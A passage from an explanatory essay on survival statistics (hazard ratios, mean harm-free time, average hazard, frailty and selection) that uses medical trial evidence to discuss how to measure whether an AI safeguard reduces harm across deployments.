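where S_C(t) is the probability of not yet being censored and R₀(t) is mean harm-free time up to t under the old safeguard. If harm is rare and everyone reaches the horizon, the first weight stays close to 1 and the second falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. The log-rank test thus counts all harms almost equally, while the test of means nearly ignores the late ones. When hazards are proportional, late harms are as informative as early ones. The relative efficiency of the test of means is then the square of its average weight divided by the average squared weight, (1/2)² / (1/3) = 0.75.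 It needs a third more deployments for the same power.

Cumulative incidence at the horizon also counts every harm equally, so this loss disappears when harms are rare. The next table applies the same theory to a constant hazard when every deployment is followed to the horizon. An efficiency of 0.80 means the test needs 25% more deployments than the log-rank test.

| Harm-free at the horizon, old safeguard | Efficiency of comparing cumulative incidence | Efficiency of comparing mean harm-free time |
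|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.90 |

In tests of this kind, an operator who compares cumulative incidence instead of using the hazard ratio loses almost no statistical power. The loss would be larger if deployments started at different times and many had not yet reached the horizon, because the estimate at the horizon would depend on the few that had. The log-rank test can also use harms that occur after the horizon, which Magirr and colleagues consider another practical advantage.

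Departures from proportional hazards matter more than any of this. If harm is rare and a safeguard works only during the first half of the period, the same formulas imply that the log-rank test needs about 1.7 times as many deployments as the test of means. If the safeguard works only during the second half, the test of means needs more than five times as many as the log-rank test. *Visualizing hypothesis tests in survival analysis under anticipated delayed effects (2023)* warns of such a loss of power in cancer trials, where immunotherapy often takes months to work, and finds that a well-chosen weighted log-rank test can be much more powerful. *A two-step approach for analyzing time to event data under non-proportional hazards (2024)* reports that tests of mean survival also have little power when hazards cross. Their power depends on where the curves cross, because a test of means easily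 detects B's long early lead over A.

Simulations with fading effects favour comparing mean survival time up to a fixed horizon over using the log-rank test. In *Strong Simultaneous Inference for Restricted Mean Survival Time Processes in Multi-Arm Trials* (2026), the test of means had power between 0.795 and 0.871 for horizons between 9 and 24 months, while the log-rank test had between 0.679 and 0.832 when follow-up stopped at the same horizons. In other comparisons, no test was consistently more powerful. *Quantifying treatment differences in confirmatory trials under non-proportional hazards* (Jiménez, 2019) reports similar power for the two tests under several patterns of non-proportional hazards. Dana-Farber's *For Analyzing Clinical Trial Data, One Size* describes a comparison of six tests in which the test of means had the most power for overall survival, but all six had about equal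 power for progression-free survival.

An operator may also want to show that a cheaper safeguard is not much worse than the current one. Medical researchers test this kind of claim with a non-inferiority trial. According to *A Repurposing Programme Evaluating Transdermal Oestradiol Patches*, mean survival gives more power than a Cox model in nearly all non-inferiority trials, even when hazards are proportional. Magirr and colleagues leave such trials out of their comparison because such trials raise special considerations.

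### The average hazard as a compromise

*Ratio and Difference of Average Hazard with Survival Weight*, by Uno and Horiguchi, proposes the average hazard, which is cumulative incidence divided by mean harm-free time. It has the units of a rate but doesn't assume proportional hazards. For the two-type population at month five, the average hazard is 0.656/2.89 = 0.227 harms per harm-free month under the old safeguard and 0.467/3.64 = 0.128 under the new one. The ratio of new to old is 0.57, with a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.67 for 500 deployments per group. The Cox estimate is almost the same, at 0.58.

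Unlike the Cox ratio, the average hazard gives each group its own absolute figure. *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* presents this as its main advantage over the older average hazard ratio, which describes only the contrast between groups. The familiar rate of observed harms divided by total observation time usually depends on when observation stopped, but the average hazard up to a fixed horizon does not, as Meng and colleagues explain in *Efficient and Debiased Learning of Average Hazard*. If one group's survival curve is never below another's, its average hazard cannot be higher.

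Uno and Horiguchi found the average hazard almost as powerful as the Cox model under proportional hazards and sometimes more powerful when an effect was delayed. The weights in *A Cosine-Projection Framework* help explain this. The weight for the average hazard is S₀(τ) + (1 − S₀(τ)) × (the weight for mean harm-free time), so it does not fall to zero at the horizon. If the hazard under the old safeguard is constant and nobody drops out, this simplifies to S₀(t), which is the log-rank weight.

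The average hazard is still only a partial solution. It is non-collapsible because it weights each type of deployment by the harm-free time that type contributes. In the two-type population, frail deployments contribute 32% of the harm-free time under the old safeguard and 39% under the new one, so the overall ratio is 0.57 although the ratio within each type is 0.50. This overall ratio has a clearer causal meaning than the Cox ratio because it compares two quantities calculated for everyone who started. But a reader could still mistake 0.57 for the factor by which the safeguard changes each deployment's hazard.

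The average hazard is lower for system B up to about 10.8 months and lower for system A after that. This reversal falls between those for cumulative incidence, at 9.6 months, and mean harm-free time, at 17.9 months. At one year, A therefore has both the lower average hazard and the lower cumulative incidence, but the average hazard ratio of 1.06 doesn't show that B's deployments had more harm-free time. An operator who reports the average hazard can avoid this problem by also reporting the cumulative incidence and mean harm-free time used to calculate it.

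## The case for keeping the hazard ratio

Post and colleagues open their 2024 paper by stating as a known fact that the hazard ratio "lacks a useful causal interpretation", even in a randomised trial. If they are right, an operator has little reason to report one alongside cumulative incidence and mean harm-free time. But *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* concludes that such concerns "may be overstated", and several papers since 2022 have defended the ratio outright. The defence consists of a formal argument about what counts as a causal effect and several practical arguments for working with hazards.

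### Three definitions of a causal effect

Ying and Xu (2023), in *On Defense of the Hazard Ratio*, check the ratio against three standard definitions of a causal effect. One, from a textbook by Hernán and Robins, involves two distributions of the time to first harm, one if every deployment had the new safeguard and the other if every deployment had the old one. A population causal effect is any comparison between a number calculated from the first distribution and a number calculated by the same rule, called a functional, from the second. The number can be the median, the cumulative incidence at month five, or the hazard at month five, which is the density of harm times at that point divided by the share of deployments still harm-free. The textbook lists hazards among its examples, although Hernán criticised the hazard ratio in 2010.

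By Judea Pearl's definition, the causal effect is the whole distribution of outcomes under each safeguard. The hazard function and the survival curve determine each other, so a comparison of hazard functions also meets this definition.

Donald Rubin's definition is stricter because it requires comparing outcomes in the same set of units. In the two-type population where the new safeguard halves every hazard, about 267 of 500 deployments would be harm-free at month five under the new safeguard and 173 under the old, so the two sets of survivors differ. Ying and Xu accept that the ratio at a given time, as usually written, fails this test. They reply that the hazard is also the speed at which log S(t) falls, and that S(t) covers every deployment that started. But the ratio at month five is still 0.70 when written this way, and it still isn't the safeguard's effect on a surviving deployment.

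Ying and Xu also claim to prove that there is no selection bias. They redraw the causal diagram using the survival each subject would have if everyone received a given treatment. In that diagram, random assignment is unrelated to frailty among the subjects who would survive under the new treatment, and among those who would survive under the old one. This is correct, but it shows only that the survivors in each trial arm represent those who would survive if everyone received that arm's treatment. The proof therefore supports the ratio as a comparison of two possible populations, but their survivors still differ in frailty. In the two-type population, frail deployments make up 27% of one set of survivors and 12% of the other.

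Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, defend the hazard ratio without denying that selection occurs. They prefer to call this selection a "collider effect" rather than a bias, because an effective treatment should produce it. They add that it has little to do with time. If a treatment improves any continuous outcome, then among patients whose results exceed some threshold, frailty will be more common in the treated than in the untreated.

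One proposal is to compare the two hazard functions over the whole follow-up instead of at a single moment. The causal diagram then has one outcome, each subject's complete history, and no separate node for survival to time t where arrows could meet. Since random assignment comes before the whole history, any difference between the hazard functions is an effect of the treatment. But this reading requires both functions. An operator who knows only their ratio, even at every time, cannot work out either survival curve.

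### Interpretations that include every deployment

If hazards are proportional, even critics accept one causal interpretation of the hazard ratio. Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, rearrange S₁(t) = S₀(t)^HR to give

HR = log S₁(t) / log S₀(t).

The ratio of the logarithms of the two survival probabilities compares one population under two treatments, because both probabilities refer to everyone who started. For example, if 80% of deployments are harm-free at some time under the old safeguard and 89.4% under the new one, the logarithms are −0.223 and −0.112, and their ratio is 0.5. Martinussen and colleagues call this contrast causal but not insightful, because the logarithm makes it hard to interpret. They say the same number is not causal when read as a ratio of hazards, because the two hazards describe different groups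 of survivors.

Because −log S(t) is the cumulative hazard, an analyst can calculate this ratio at any horizon without assuming proportional hazards. It is below one exactly when cumulative incidence is lower under the new safeguard. In the earlier reversal example, the hazard ratio at month two was about 2.3 even though the new safeguard halved every deployment's hazard. The ratio of cumulative hazards at month two is 0.82, which is correctly below one. This ratio is still non-collapsible. In the first two-type population, it is 0.59 at month five, the same number as the exponent calculated earlier.

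Another interpretation uses pairs. Pick one deployment at random from those with the new safeguard and one from those with the old. While both are harm-free, the new one fails at rate HR × h₀(t) and the old one at rate h₀(t), so the new one's share of the total is the same at every time. The chance that it fails first is therefore

P(T₁ < T₀) = HR / (1 + HR),

provided that at least one of the two eventually fails. With a hazard ratio of 0.5, the new deployment fails first in one pair out of three. Beyersmann and colleagues credit De Neve and Gerds (2020) with this interpretation and consider it causal because it depends only on the two survival curves. They note that it becomes less straightforward if the hazard ratio changes over time.

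The pairwise chance is easy to explain, but it can mislead when harms are rare. If 0.1% of deployments under the old safeguard cause harm by the horizon, and the hazard ratio is 0.5, the deployment with the new safeguard causes harm first in 0.05% of pairs, the one with the old safeguard does in 0.1%, and neither causes harm in 99.85%. The one-in-three chance that the new deployment causes harm first applies only to the 0.15% of pairs in which any harm occurs.

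Each pair also compares two different deployments. In the two-type population, the deployment under the new safeguard eventually fails first in 33% of pairs if the analyst matches deployments by type. Ignoring type raises this to 37%, because some pairs then match a frail deployment under the new safeguard with a robust one under the old. Neither figure is the chance that a given deployment would fail sooner under the new safeguard than under the old, which no trial can measure because each deployment runs under only one of them.

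### An effect on the starting population

Edelmann (2025), in *Revisiting Hazard Ratios*, argues that much of the dispute comes from confusing whether the hazard ratio is mathematically a causal effect with whether it has a meaningful interpretation. His first proposition is that the hazard ratio at time t is a causal effect for the population at the start of follow-up, which follows from the textbook definition. His second is that in general it is not a causal effect for any group still at risk at time t, meaning individuals who would reach time t without the event under either treatment. He defines the group this way because it makes little sense to speak of an effect at month five on someone who would already have had the event under one of the treatments.

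His counterexample can be restated for deployments. There are three groups of equal size, and the hazards are per month.

| Group | Under the old safeguard | Under the new safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant hazard of 1 | Constant hazard of 1 |
| 2 | All fail before 0.69 months | None fail before 0.69 months, then a hazard of 1 |
| 3 | None fail before 0.69 months, then a hazard of 5 | All fail before 0.69 months |

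In Edelmann's example, the overall survival curves are identical until 0.69 months, when half of all deployments have caused harm under either safeguard. The curves then separate, and at one month 37% of deployments are harm-free under the new safeguard and 19% under the old. Just after the separation, the hazard ratio is 0.27. Yet only deployments in group 1 would last beyond 0.69 months under both safeguards, and in that group the safeguard makes no difference. An operator choosing at the start, without knowing the groups, should still prefer the new safeguard, and the 0.27 correctly reflects its later advantage for the population as a whole.

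This example is artificial, but it corrects a common assumption. Two survival curves can coincide at first and separate later either because the treatment affected nobody early on or because its early benefits and harms cancelled each other out. The curves look the same in both cases. Beyersmann and colleagues had written that it is "certainly correct" to call such a treatment ineffective in the first period and beneficial in the second, but that is wrong if early benefits and harms cancelled out.

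Survival curves also don't show how a new safeguard affects the deployments that would reach month five under both it and the old one. In the two-type population, halving each deployment's constant hazard gives the same curves as doubling each deployment's time to harm. If the new safeguard doubles the times, any deployment that would reach month five under the old safeguard would reach at least month ten under the new one. None of these deployments would fail at month five under the new safeguard, so their hazard ratio would be zero. If a deployment's times to harm under the two safeguards were instead related only through frailty, the ratio in this group would be 0.50. Edelmann concludes that there is no satisfactory measure of the effect at a later time without assumptions about how the two times are related.

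His two propositions are compatible with most of what each side says. Defenders can say that if every deployment had the new safeguard instead of the old, the failure rate at month five among those still harm-free would be 30% lower. Critics can reply that the safeguard cuts every deployment's hazard by 50%, not 30%. Bartlett and colleagues accept both statements. They cite Fay and Li's *Causal interpretation of the hazard ratio in randomized clinical trials* (2024) to support their warning that frailty generally rules out an individual-level interpretation. The two sides still disagree about whether a number with such an indirect meaning is useful.

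### Censoring

The main practical argument for the hazard ratio is that analysts can estimate hazards from incomplete data. Deployments that leave observation early do not distort the failure rate among those that remain, as long as censoring is unrelated to the risk of failure, as analysts usually assume. *Intention-to-Treat Comparisons in Randomized Trials* (Prentice and Aragaki, 2022) calls hazards fundamental because they can be estimated this way.

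Beyersmann and colleagues show that the end of observation can even depend on the events themselves. They imagine a trial with two patients that stops at the first event. One patient's event then ends observation of the other, but the estimate remains valid because knowing about one patient does not change the other's hazard. By the same reasoning, a developer could stop an evaluation as soon as 50 deployments had caused harm.

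This is a strong argument for estimating hazards but a weak one for summarising them as a single ratio. The Kaplan–Meier method uses the hazard at each time to calculate cumulative incidence, which critics of the ratio prefer. The ratio is also more fragile than cumulative incidence, because dropout can change it when hazards are not proportional, as it did for systems A and B. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* (Gorfine and Nevo, 2026) suggests avoiding this problem by setting a common horizon and allowing censoring only at the planned end of follow-up. An evaluation would meet this condition if every agent run continued to the same step limit unless harm came first.

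### Several kinds of harm

Hazards are more useful when a deployment can fail in more than one way. Beyersmann and colleagues discuss trials of vandetanib for thyroid cancer and abiraterone for prostate cancer. Both drugs roughly halved the hazard of progression or death, with hazard ratios of 0.46 and 0.53. In submissions to a German assessment body, the companies also reported that significantly more patients had adverse events on the new drugs. But the drugs had delayed progression, so patients took them for longer and had more time to have an adverse event. When the companies compared the hazards of adverse events instead, they found no significant increase.

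A safeguard could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent can destroy data or leak it, and the first harm ends the deployment. The safeguard lowers the hazard of destruction from 0.10 to 0.05 a month and leaves the hazard of a leak at 0.02.

| First harm within 12 months | Old safeguard | New safeguard | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data destroyed | 63.6% | 40.6% | 0.50 |
| Data leaked | 12.7% | 16.2% | 1.00 |
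| Either | 76.3% | 56.8% | 0.58 |

An operator who saw only that the cumulative incidence of leaks rose from 12.7% to 16.2% might blame the safeguard for the leaks. The hazards show that it rose because more deployments last long enough to leak something. The increase is still a causal effect of the safeguard. Gorfine and Nevo note that a treatment can change the cumulative incidence of one event solely by changing the hazard of another. So cumulative incidence, the measure that critics prefer, can be causal and still be easy to misinterpret.

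But frailty can undermine this use of hazards. Suppose half the deployments are prone to both harms. Under the old safeguard, the prone half have monthly hazards of 0.40 for destruction and 0.05 for a leak, compared with 0.05 and 0.01 for the rest. The new safeguard halves only the destruction hazards. No deployment's leak hazard changes, but at month five the hazard ratio for leaks is 1.35 because leak-prone deployments make up a larger share of those that have survived. An operator could mistake this for evidence that the new safeguard causes leaks.

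Gorfine and Nevo also question whether an intervention can reduce one hazard and leave the other alone. They think this is possible only if the treatment has distinct components with well-defined effects on each kind of event. AI safeguards may meet this condition more often than drugs do. For example, if an agent can destroy data only through its file tools and leak it only over the network, the operator can restrict the file tools and network access separately.

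### Following risk over time

Ying and Xu compare survival to distance and the hazard to velocity. A cumulative measure changes only after the hazard has changed, so the hazard is the natural measure of current risk. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers measured vaccine effectiveness as one minus the hazard ratio, and some estimated a separate ratio for each month after the first dose.

Prentice and Aragaki defend the hazard ratio with data from the Women's Health Initiative, which Hernán also used as an example. One of its trials assigned 16,608 postmenopausal women to combined hormone therapy or a placebo. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.81 in the first year, 1.34 in the second, and 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.14) from the sixth year onwards. Earlier observational studies had missed the initial increase in risk. The increase is hard to see in average disease-free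 time, which the therapy shortened by 1.1 days per woman over the first two years. The average hazard ratio over the same period was 1.48.

The trial's result for breast cancer had larger consequences. While women were taking the assigned treatment, 205 in the hormone group and 155 in the placebo group developed breast cancer. Prentice and Aragaki report p-values of 0.05 from the log-rank test, 0.17 from a comparison of restricted mean survival times, and 0.004 from a Cox model that allowed the hazard ratio to change over time. Breast cancer was a key reason for stopping the trial early in 2002, and about 70% of the roughly six million women using this regimen stopped taking it afterwards.

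For rare harms, this is good evidence against relying on mean harm-free time alone. It is weaker evidence against cumulative incidence, which Prentice and Aragaki did not include in their comparison of tests. Comparing cumulative incidence loses almost no power for rare harms if everyone reaches the horizon, as the earlier efficiency calculations showed. But in this trial the treatment period varied from about 3.5 to 8.5 years depending on when a woman enrolled, so a comparison at a late horizon would have relied on fewer women.

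Hazards that change over time still need careful interpretation. Ying and Xu give the example of organ transplants, which raise a patient's risk just after surgery and lower it later. They accept that the hazards would show a similar pattern if surgery killed the frailest patients and did nothing for the others. They suggest using the survival curves to tell these cases apart. If a transplant helps nobody, its survival curve can never rise above the curve without a transplant, so curves that cross show a benefit for at least some patients. The same test would work for safeguards, but it uses the survival curves, not the hazard ratio, and some deployments may benefit even if the curves never cross.

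### When harm is rare

Defenders also point out that the problems shrink when events are rare. The hazard ratio is then close to the risk ratio, and Bartlett and colleagues note that frailty matters less. Under gamma frailty with a variance of 1, a safeguard that halves every hazard has an observed hazard ratio of 0.503 once 1% of the old group has caused harm.

But rarity in the whole population is not always enough, because a harm can be rare overall and common among a few deployments. Suppose 1% of deployments have users who persistently try to misuse the system. These deployments have a hazard of 2 a month under the old safeguard and 1 under the new one, and no other deployment can cause the harm. By the end of month two, about 98 in 10,000 deployments have caused harm under the old safeguard and 86 under the new. The risk ratio is 0.88, and a Cox model fitted to both months gives nearly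 the same figure. But the hazard ratio at the end of month two is 3.7, because most of the misused deployments in the old group have already caused harm.

When harms are rare, an operator can treat a single hazard ratio for the whole follow-up as a risk ratio, but it may not show how much the safeguard reduces each deployment's hazard, which in this example is by half.

### What the defenders concede

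Most defenders of the hazard ratio would not report it alone. Prentice and Aragaki want absolute risks alongside it. They think restricted mean survival may suit common outcomes, while relative measures may suit rare ones. Beyersmann and colleagues want analysts to convert hazards into probabilities much more routinely.

Of those who defend the hazard ratio, Bartlett and colleagues concede the most. They ended the abstract of their January 2026 preprint by arguing that hazard ratios "retain a valid causal interpretation". They end the published abstract by suggesting that other measures may be preferable, although they still defend the population-level interpretation in the article.

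Edelmann agrees that researchers should report survival probabilities more often, but he points out that these measures cannot show a treatment's effect at a later time. An operator may well want to know whether a safeguard still works for deployments that have already run for five months, and comparing all the deployments that started doesn't show that.

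## Whether a hazard ratio moving toward one shows a fading safeguard

Suppose a new safeguard has a hazard ratio of 0.50 when deployments start and 0.70 five months later. Its effect may be fading, perhaps because users have learned to get around it, in which case the operator should look for a replacement. But selection alone produces the same rise in the first two-type population, where replacing the safeguard would be a mistake.

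Critics and defenders of the hazard ratio agree that selection can push it toward one, but disagree about whether selection is strong enough to explain the changes researchers see. Much of the argument has been about a single medical trial.

### The hormone therapy trial

That trial is the Women's Health Initiative's comparison of combined hormone therapy (an oestrogen and a progestin) with a placebo. Many researchers had expected the hormones to protect the heart. Instead, the yearly hazard ratios for coronary heart disease, as Prentice and Aragaki report them, began well above one:

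| Year after assignment | Hazard ratio, hormones to placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.09 to 3.01 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.82 to 2.18 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 0.64 to 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.74 to 2.12 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.81 to 2.59 |
| 6 and later | 0.70 | 0.42 to 1.14 |

The ratio for the whole period was 1.24. If the groups were reversed, the placebo would look like a safeguard whose ratio began at 0.55 and ended at 1.43.

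Hernán treated the first-year ratio as the trustworthy one and attributed the later fall to built-in selection. In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz and colleagues object that he never calculated whether selection could produce a fall that large.

The fall is also less certain than it looks from the first and last ratios alone. The ratios for years two to five show no clear trend. A rough test based on the six intervals does not reject a constant ratio (p ≈ 0.18), although a test for a steady decline does (p ≈ 0.03).

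Prentice and Aragaki think the effect of the hormones depends on time. They would tell a patient that women assigned to the hormones had about an 80% higher risk in the first year, but no clear increase over a longer period. That statement is true under either explanation because it only compares the two groups. They also report that a large observational study agreed well with the trial once the analysis let the hazard ratio change over time. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but selection could have affected both studies.

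The trial's other outcomes are more informative. The hazard ratio for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, was 1.98 during treatment (87 women in the hormone group and 41 in the placebo group had one) and 0.89 afterwards. Fewer than 1% of the women had had an embolism by the end of treatment, and the ratio fell when treatment ended, so a fading effect is much more plausible than selection. Frailty would have pulled the ratio for breast cancer toward one, but that ratio rose during treatment after a brief initial dip and barely changed when treatment ended (1.23 during treatment and 1.29 afterwards).

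*Point*, a paper on studies that enrol people who are already taking a drug, describes another pattern for clots in the veins, in which the hazard ratio peaked early, then fell but stayed above one. So the same women showed different patterns for different diseases. Selection is still possible, since a woman can be frail for one disease and robust for another, but the difference is evidence against a single general frailty explaining all the patterns.

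### How much frailty it takes

Abrahamowicz and colleagues measured the effect of selection by simulating trials in which the treatment's true effect never changed. In most scenarios, each trial had 4,000 participants, half of them treated, and lasted ten years. A participant's hazard depended on treatment, age, sex and an unmeasured susceptibility, or frailty. They then fitted Cox models that included age and sex but not frailty, first for the whole trial and then for each year separately. They repeated this 1,000 times for each scenario.

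They express bias as a percentage of the true logarithm of the hazard ratio. If the true ratio is 2, a bias of 50% toward one gives an estimate of 1.41, and a bias of 100% gives 1. The following table converts their results to hazard ratios for three scenarios in which half the participants are frail and treatment doubles every participant's hazard.

| Hazard of frail participants relative to others | Participants with an event | Ratio, whole trial | Year 2 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
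|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 49% | 1.77 | 1.91 | 1.68 | 1.54 |
| 10 times | 57% | 1.53 | 1.74 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| 25 times | 62% | 1.34 | 1.28 | 0.93 | 1.40 |

With a fivefold difference, the treatment still looks clearly harmful in year 10, but with a 25-fold difference, the treatment looks slightly protective in year 6. The hazard ratio then rises again, as it did in the first two-type population.

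Abrahamowicz and colleagues regard differences in frailty of 15-fold or more as extreme, because epidemiologists almost never report a risk factor that strong. But frailty may differ this much more often than single risk factors do, because it combines the effects of everything the researchers did not measure.

A single yearly hazard ratio that crosses one is weak evidence of a reversal, whatever its cause. In one set of simulations, the treatment raised every participant's hazard by 30%, and frail participants had ten times the hazard of others. With 4,000 participants, 38% of the year-10 estimates fell below one, but 14% did so by chance even in a version without frailty. With 16,000 participants, the estimates for all three final years fell below one in only 2.5% of trials.

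In simulations by Abrahamowicz and colleagues, the bias toward one was modest when events were rare. When fewer than 15% of participants had an event and frail participants had ten times the hazard of others, the bias in the yearly ratios never exceeded 18%. A safeguard that halves every hazard would then show a ratio of at most about 0.57 instead of 0.5. The simulations also covered frailty that varied by degrees, following a normal distribution on the log scale. The bias was then at most 15% for events this rare, even when participants two standard deviations above the mean had 81 times the hazard of those two below it.

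AI developers should not adopt the 18% limit as a general rule, because hazards may differ by far more than tenfold for some AI harms. Suppose 1% of deployments have users who persistently try to misuse the system, with a hazard of 0.2 a month under the old safeguard. The hazard in the other deployments is a hundredth of that, and the new safeguard halves every hazard. After ten months, only 2.8% of the old group has caused harm, but the hazard ratio has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, a bias of 27%. If the hazard in the other deployments is only a thousandth as high, the ratio reaches 0.99 by the time 1.1% of the old group has caused harm. The new safeguard would seem to have stopped working, even though it still halved every hazard.

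### Could selection have produced the hormone results?

Abrahamowicz and colleagues also ran simulations that copied the hormone trial. Each simulation had about 16,600 participants and stopped after 335 cases of heart disease, the number in the original report, so only about 2% of participants had an event. The true hazard ratio was 1.81 throughout. The researchers did not know how frailty was distributed among the women, so they tried a range of distributions with very strong effects.

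When frail women had 25 times the hazard of others, only one of 6,000 simulated trials gave an overall ratio as low as the observed 1.24, and none gave a final-period ratio as low as 0.70. When frailty varied by degrees, at most 1.5% of trials in most scenarios had an overall ratio of 1.24 or less. The share rose to 9.6% in the most extreme scenario, where frailty was highly skewed and each standard deviation increase in it quadrupled the hazard. Even then, only 0.5% of trials had a final-period ratio below 0.70.

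These results assume the true ratio was 1.81. The lower end of its interval is 1.09, and if the true effect was smaller, there would have been less for chance and a little selection to explain. Still, the simulations make it very unlikely that a constant ratio of 1.81 and frailty of these kinds produced the observed pattern.

Another possible explanation is that women stopped taking the hormones, as 42% of those assigned to them did at some point. When Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated this without frailty, the ratio declined much more clearly than in their simulations with strong frailty. But stopping wouldn't explain the full decline, because even if the risk returned to normal as soon as a woman stopped, the ratio would fall only to 0.58 × 1.81 + 0.42 × 1 ≈ 1.47 by the time 42% had stopped.

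An analysis restricted to women who kept taking their assigned treatment gave an overall ratio of 1.50 (95% interval 1.14 to 1.97). Because this is still well below the first-year ratio of 1.81, Abrahamowicz and colleagues suspect that the harm itself diminished with longer use. But the interval lies entirely inside the first-year interval, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Women who stayed on their treatment may also have differed from those who stopped.

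*Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* describes another possibility, the "timing hypothesis". Most participants started the hormones long after menopause, and later analyses suggested that the risk may be different for women who start sooner. The effect would then depend on how long after menopause a woman started the hormones, as well as on how long she had taken them.

An earlier simulation, which Stensrud and colleagues published in 2017, did reproduce the decline through selection. In the supplement to their paper, Abrahamowicz and colleagues trace this result to its assumptions. Only 3% of the simulated women could develop heart disease at all, and their hazards varied widely. The hormones also affected some women much more than others, multiplying the hazard by anything from 1 to about 25, with a mean of 1.81. When Abrahamowicz and colleagues gave the other 97% a small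 risk (1% over seven years without hormones), the ratio no longer came close to one:

| Year | Ratio if 97% of women have no risk | Ratio if those women have a 1% risk over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.37 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 1.35 |

The added risk matters because many of the later cases would then occur in women who were not especially frail, and hardly any of those women would have dropped out of the comparison. Abrahamowicz and colleagues consider it implausible that 97% of postmenopausal women cannot develop heart disease. They point out that 4.4% of the trial's participants had a history of heart disease, stroke or a temporary loss of blood supply to the brain.

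This is a strong objection for the hormone trial, but a weaker one for AI harms that require unusual permissions or a malicious user. For those harms, it could be realistic to assume that 97% of deployments have no risk, or almost none. Evidence that selection is weak in heart disease is therefore of little use for judging how strong it is when only a few deployments can cause the harm.

### Twenty-seven trials without a clear drift

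Real trials might show how common the problem is. In *How hazardous are hazard ratios?*, Strobel, Wienke and Kuß (2022) looked for selection in the patient records of 28 large randomised trials (27 in the full paper, published in 2023). They sorted each trial's patients by length of observation, deleted those with the shortest times, refitted the Cox model to the rest, and repeated this until too few events remained. If selection was affecting the hazard ratio, the ratio should have drifted as they removed more of the early data.

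In most trials, the hazard ratio and the balance of age and sex between the groups stayed fairly stable apart from random fluctuations. Strobel and colleagues concluded that this kind of selection has no practical relevance for standard Cox analyses, though they still take seriously non-collapsibility and the difficulty of interpreting hazard ratios.

They attribute the result partly to the rarity of large treatment effects in medicine. Under the gamma frailty formula given earlier, if a treatment multiplies every hazard by 0.8, the frailty variance is 1 and 10% of the control group has had an event, the observed ratio is 0.82. No trial of ordinary size could detect a drift from 0.80 to 0.82, and a drift that small would hardly matter. But a safeguard might multiply every hazard by 0.1 in a stress test where half the deployments under the old safeguard cause harm. With the same frailty variance,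 the ratio would rise from 0.10 to 0.18, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the safeguard had lost nearly half its strength. A stable ratio does not prove that the effect is stable either, because an effect that grows stronger can offset selection.

Dumas and Stensrud list the simulations and the review of trials among the arguments for continuing to use hazard ratios. They reply that, whatever the usual size of the bias, the hazard ratio and comparisons of survival may differ substantially unless the treatment does nothing, all patients have the same risk and response, or several distortions cancel out. An analyst who estimates survival directly does not have to judge whether events are rare enough to make the difference negligible.

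One of their hypothetical trials also weakens an opposing claim by Abrahamowicz and colleagues about a lung cancer trial, in which nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, began to outperform chemotherapy only after about six months. Abrahamowicz and colleagues say that selection cannot explain a growing benefit, because selection moves the hazard ratio toward one. This is true if the treatment has the same proportional effect on everyone. But in the hypothetical breast cancer trial where only the lower-risk half of patients respond, the overall ratio falls from 0.83 in the first year to 0.78 in the fifth, although no patient's response has changed. A late benefit from nivolumab is medically plausible, but the change in the ratio cannot establish it.

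### The same curves with and without fading

Comparing survival curves is a good way to choose between safeguards at the start, but it doesn't show whether one of them is fading. Suppose every deployment has a constant hazard of 0.10 a month under the old safeguard and 0.05 under the new one. The new safeguard's effect never changes, but the gap between the two curves widens to 25 percentage points at about 14 months and then narrows, because deployments eventually fail under both.

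Post and colleagues raised the problem that survival data alone cannot separate frailty from a changing effect. Musta and Mooij (2025) illustrate it with an example in *Can we detect treatment effect waning from time-to-event data?* In the control group, 80% survive the first period and 70% survive both. With treatment, the figures are 95% and 90%. The hazard ratio rises from 0.25 in the first period to 0.42 in the second, and many analysts would call this waning. The table shows two situations, restated for deployments, that both produce these figures, apart from rounding.

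| | Growing effect, type A | Growing effect, type B | Fading effect, type A | Fading effect, type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 52% | 48% | 21% | 79% |
| Hazard under old safeguard, period 1 | 37.7% | 1.2% | 94% | 0.9% |
| Hazard under old safeguard, period 2 | 0.5% | 20.6% | 85% | 11% |
| Hazard ratio, period 1 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Hazard ratio, period 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

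The safeguard becomes more effective for every deployment in one situation and less effective in the other. An analyst who did not know the types could not tell the two situations apart, even with data from unlimited deployments. The situation with a growing effect looks contrived, because nearly all the risk moves from one type to the other between periods. Musta and Mooij reply that risk can change very differently across groups, for instance when a new variant of a virus affects different people.

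They also describe two simple models of vaccine efficacy, measured as one minus the hazard ratio. If a vaccine reduces everyone's risk by the same factor, this measure can decline even though nobody's protection wanes. If a vaccine protects some people completely and others not at all, the measure can stay steady while individual protection wanes. By analogy, a filter that stops some users entirely may be getting weaker even if the hazard ratio stays steady.

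Abrahamowicz and colleagues seem to contradict this. They say flexible Cox models can reliably distinguish a changing effect from selection, especially in large data sets. They based one set of simulations on a study of more than 40,000 kidney patients, in which a transplant raised the risk of death at first and lowered it later. The test for proportional hazards rejected a constant ratio in every simulated study with this changing effect, but in only 8.7% of those with a constant effect and strong frailty. In a second set, based on a much smaller trial of aspirin, the figures were 37% and 12.4%.

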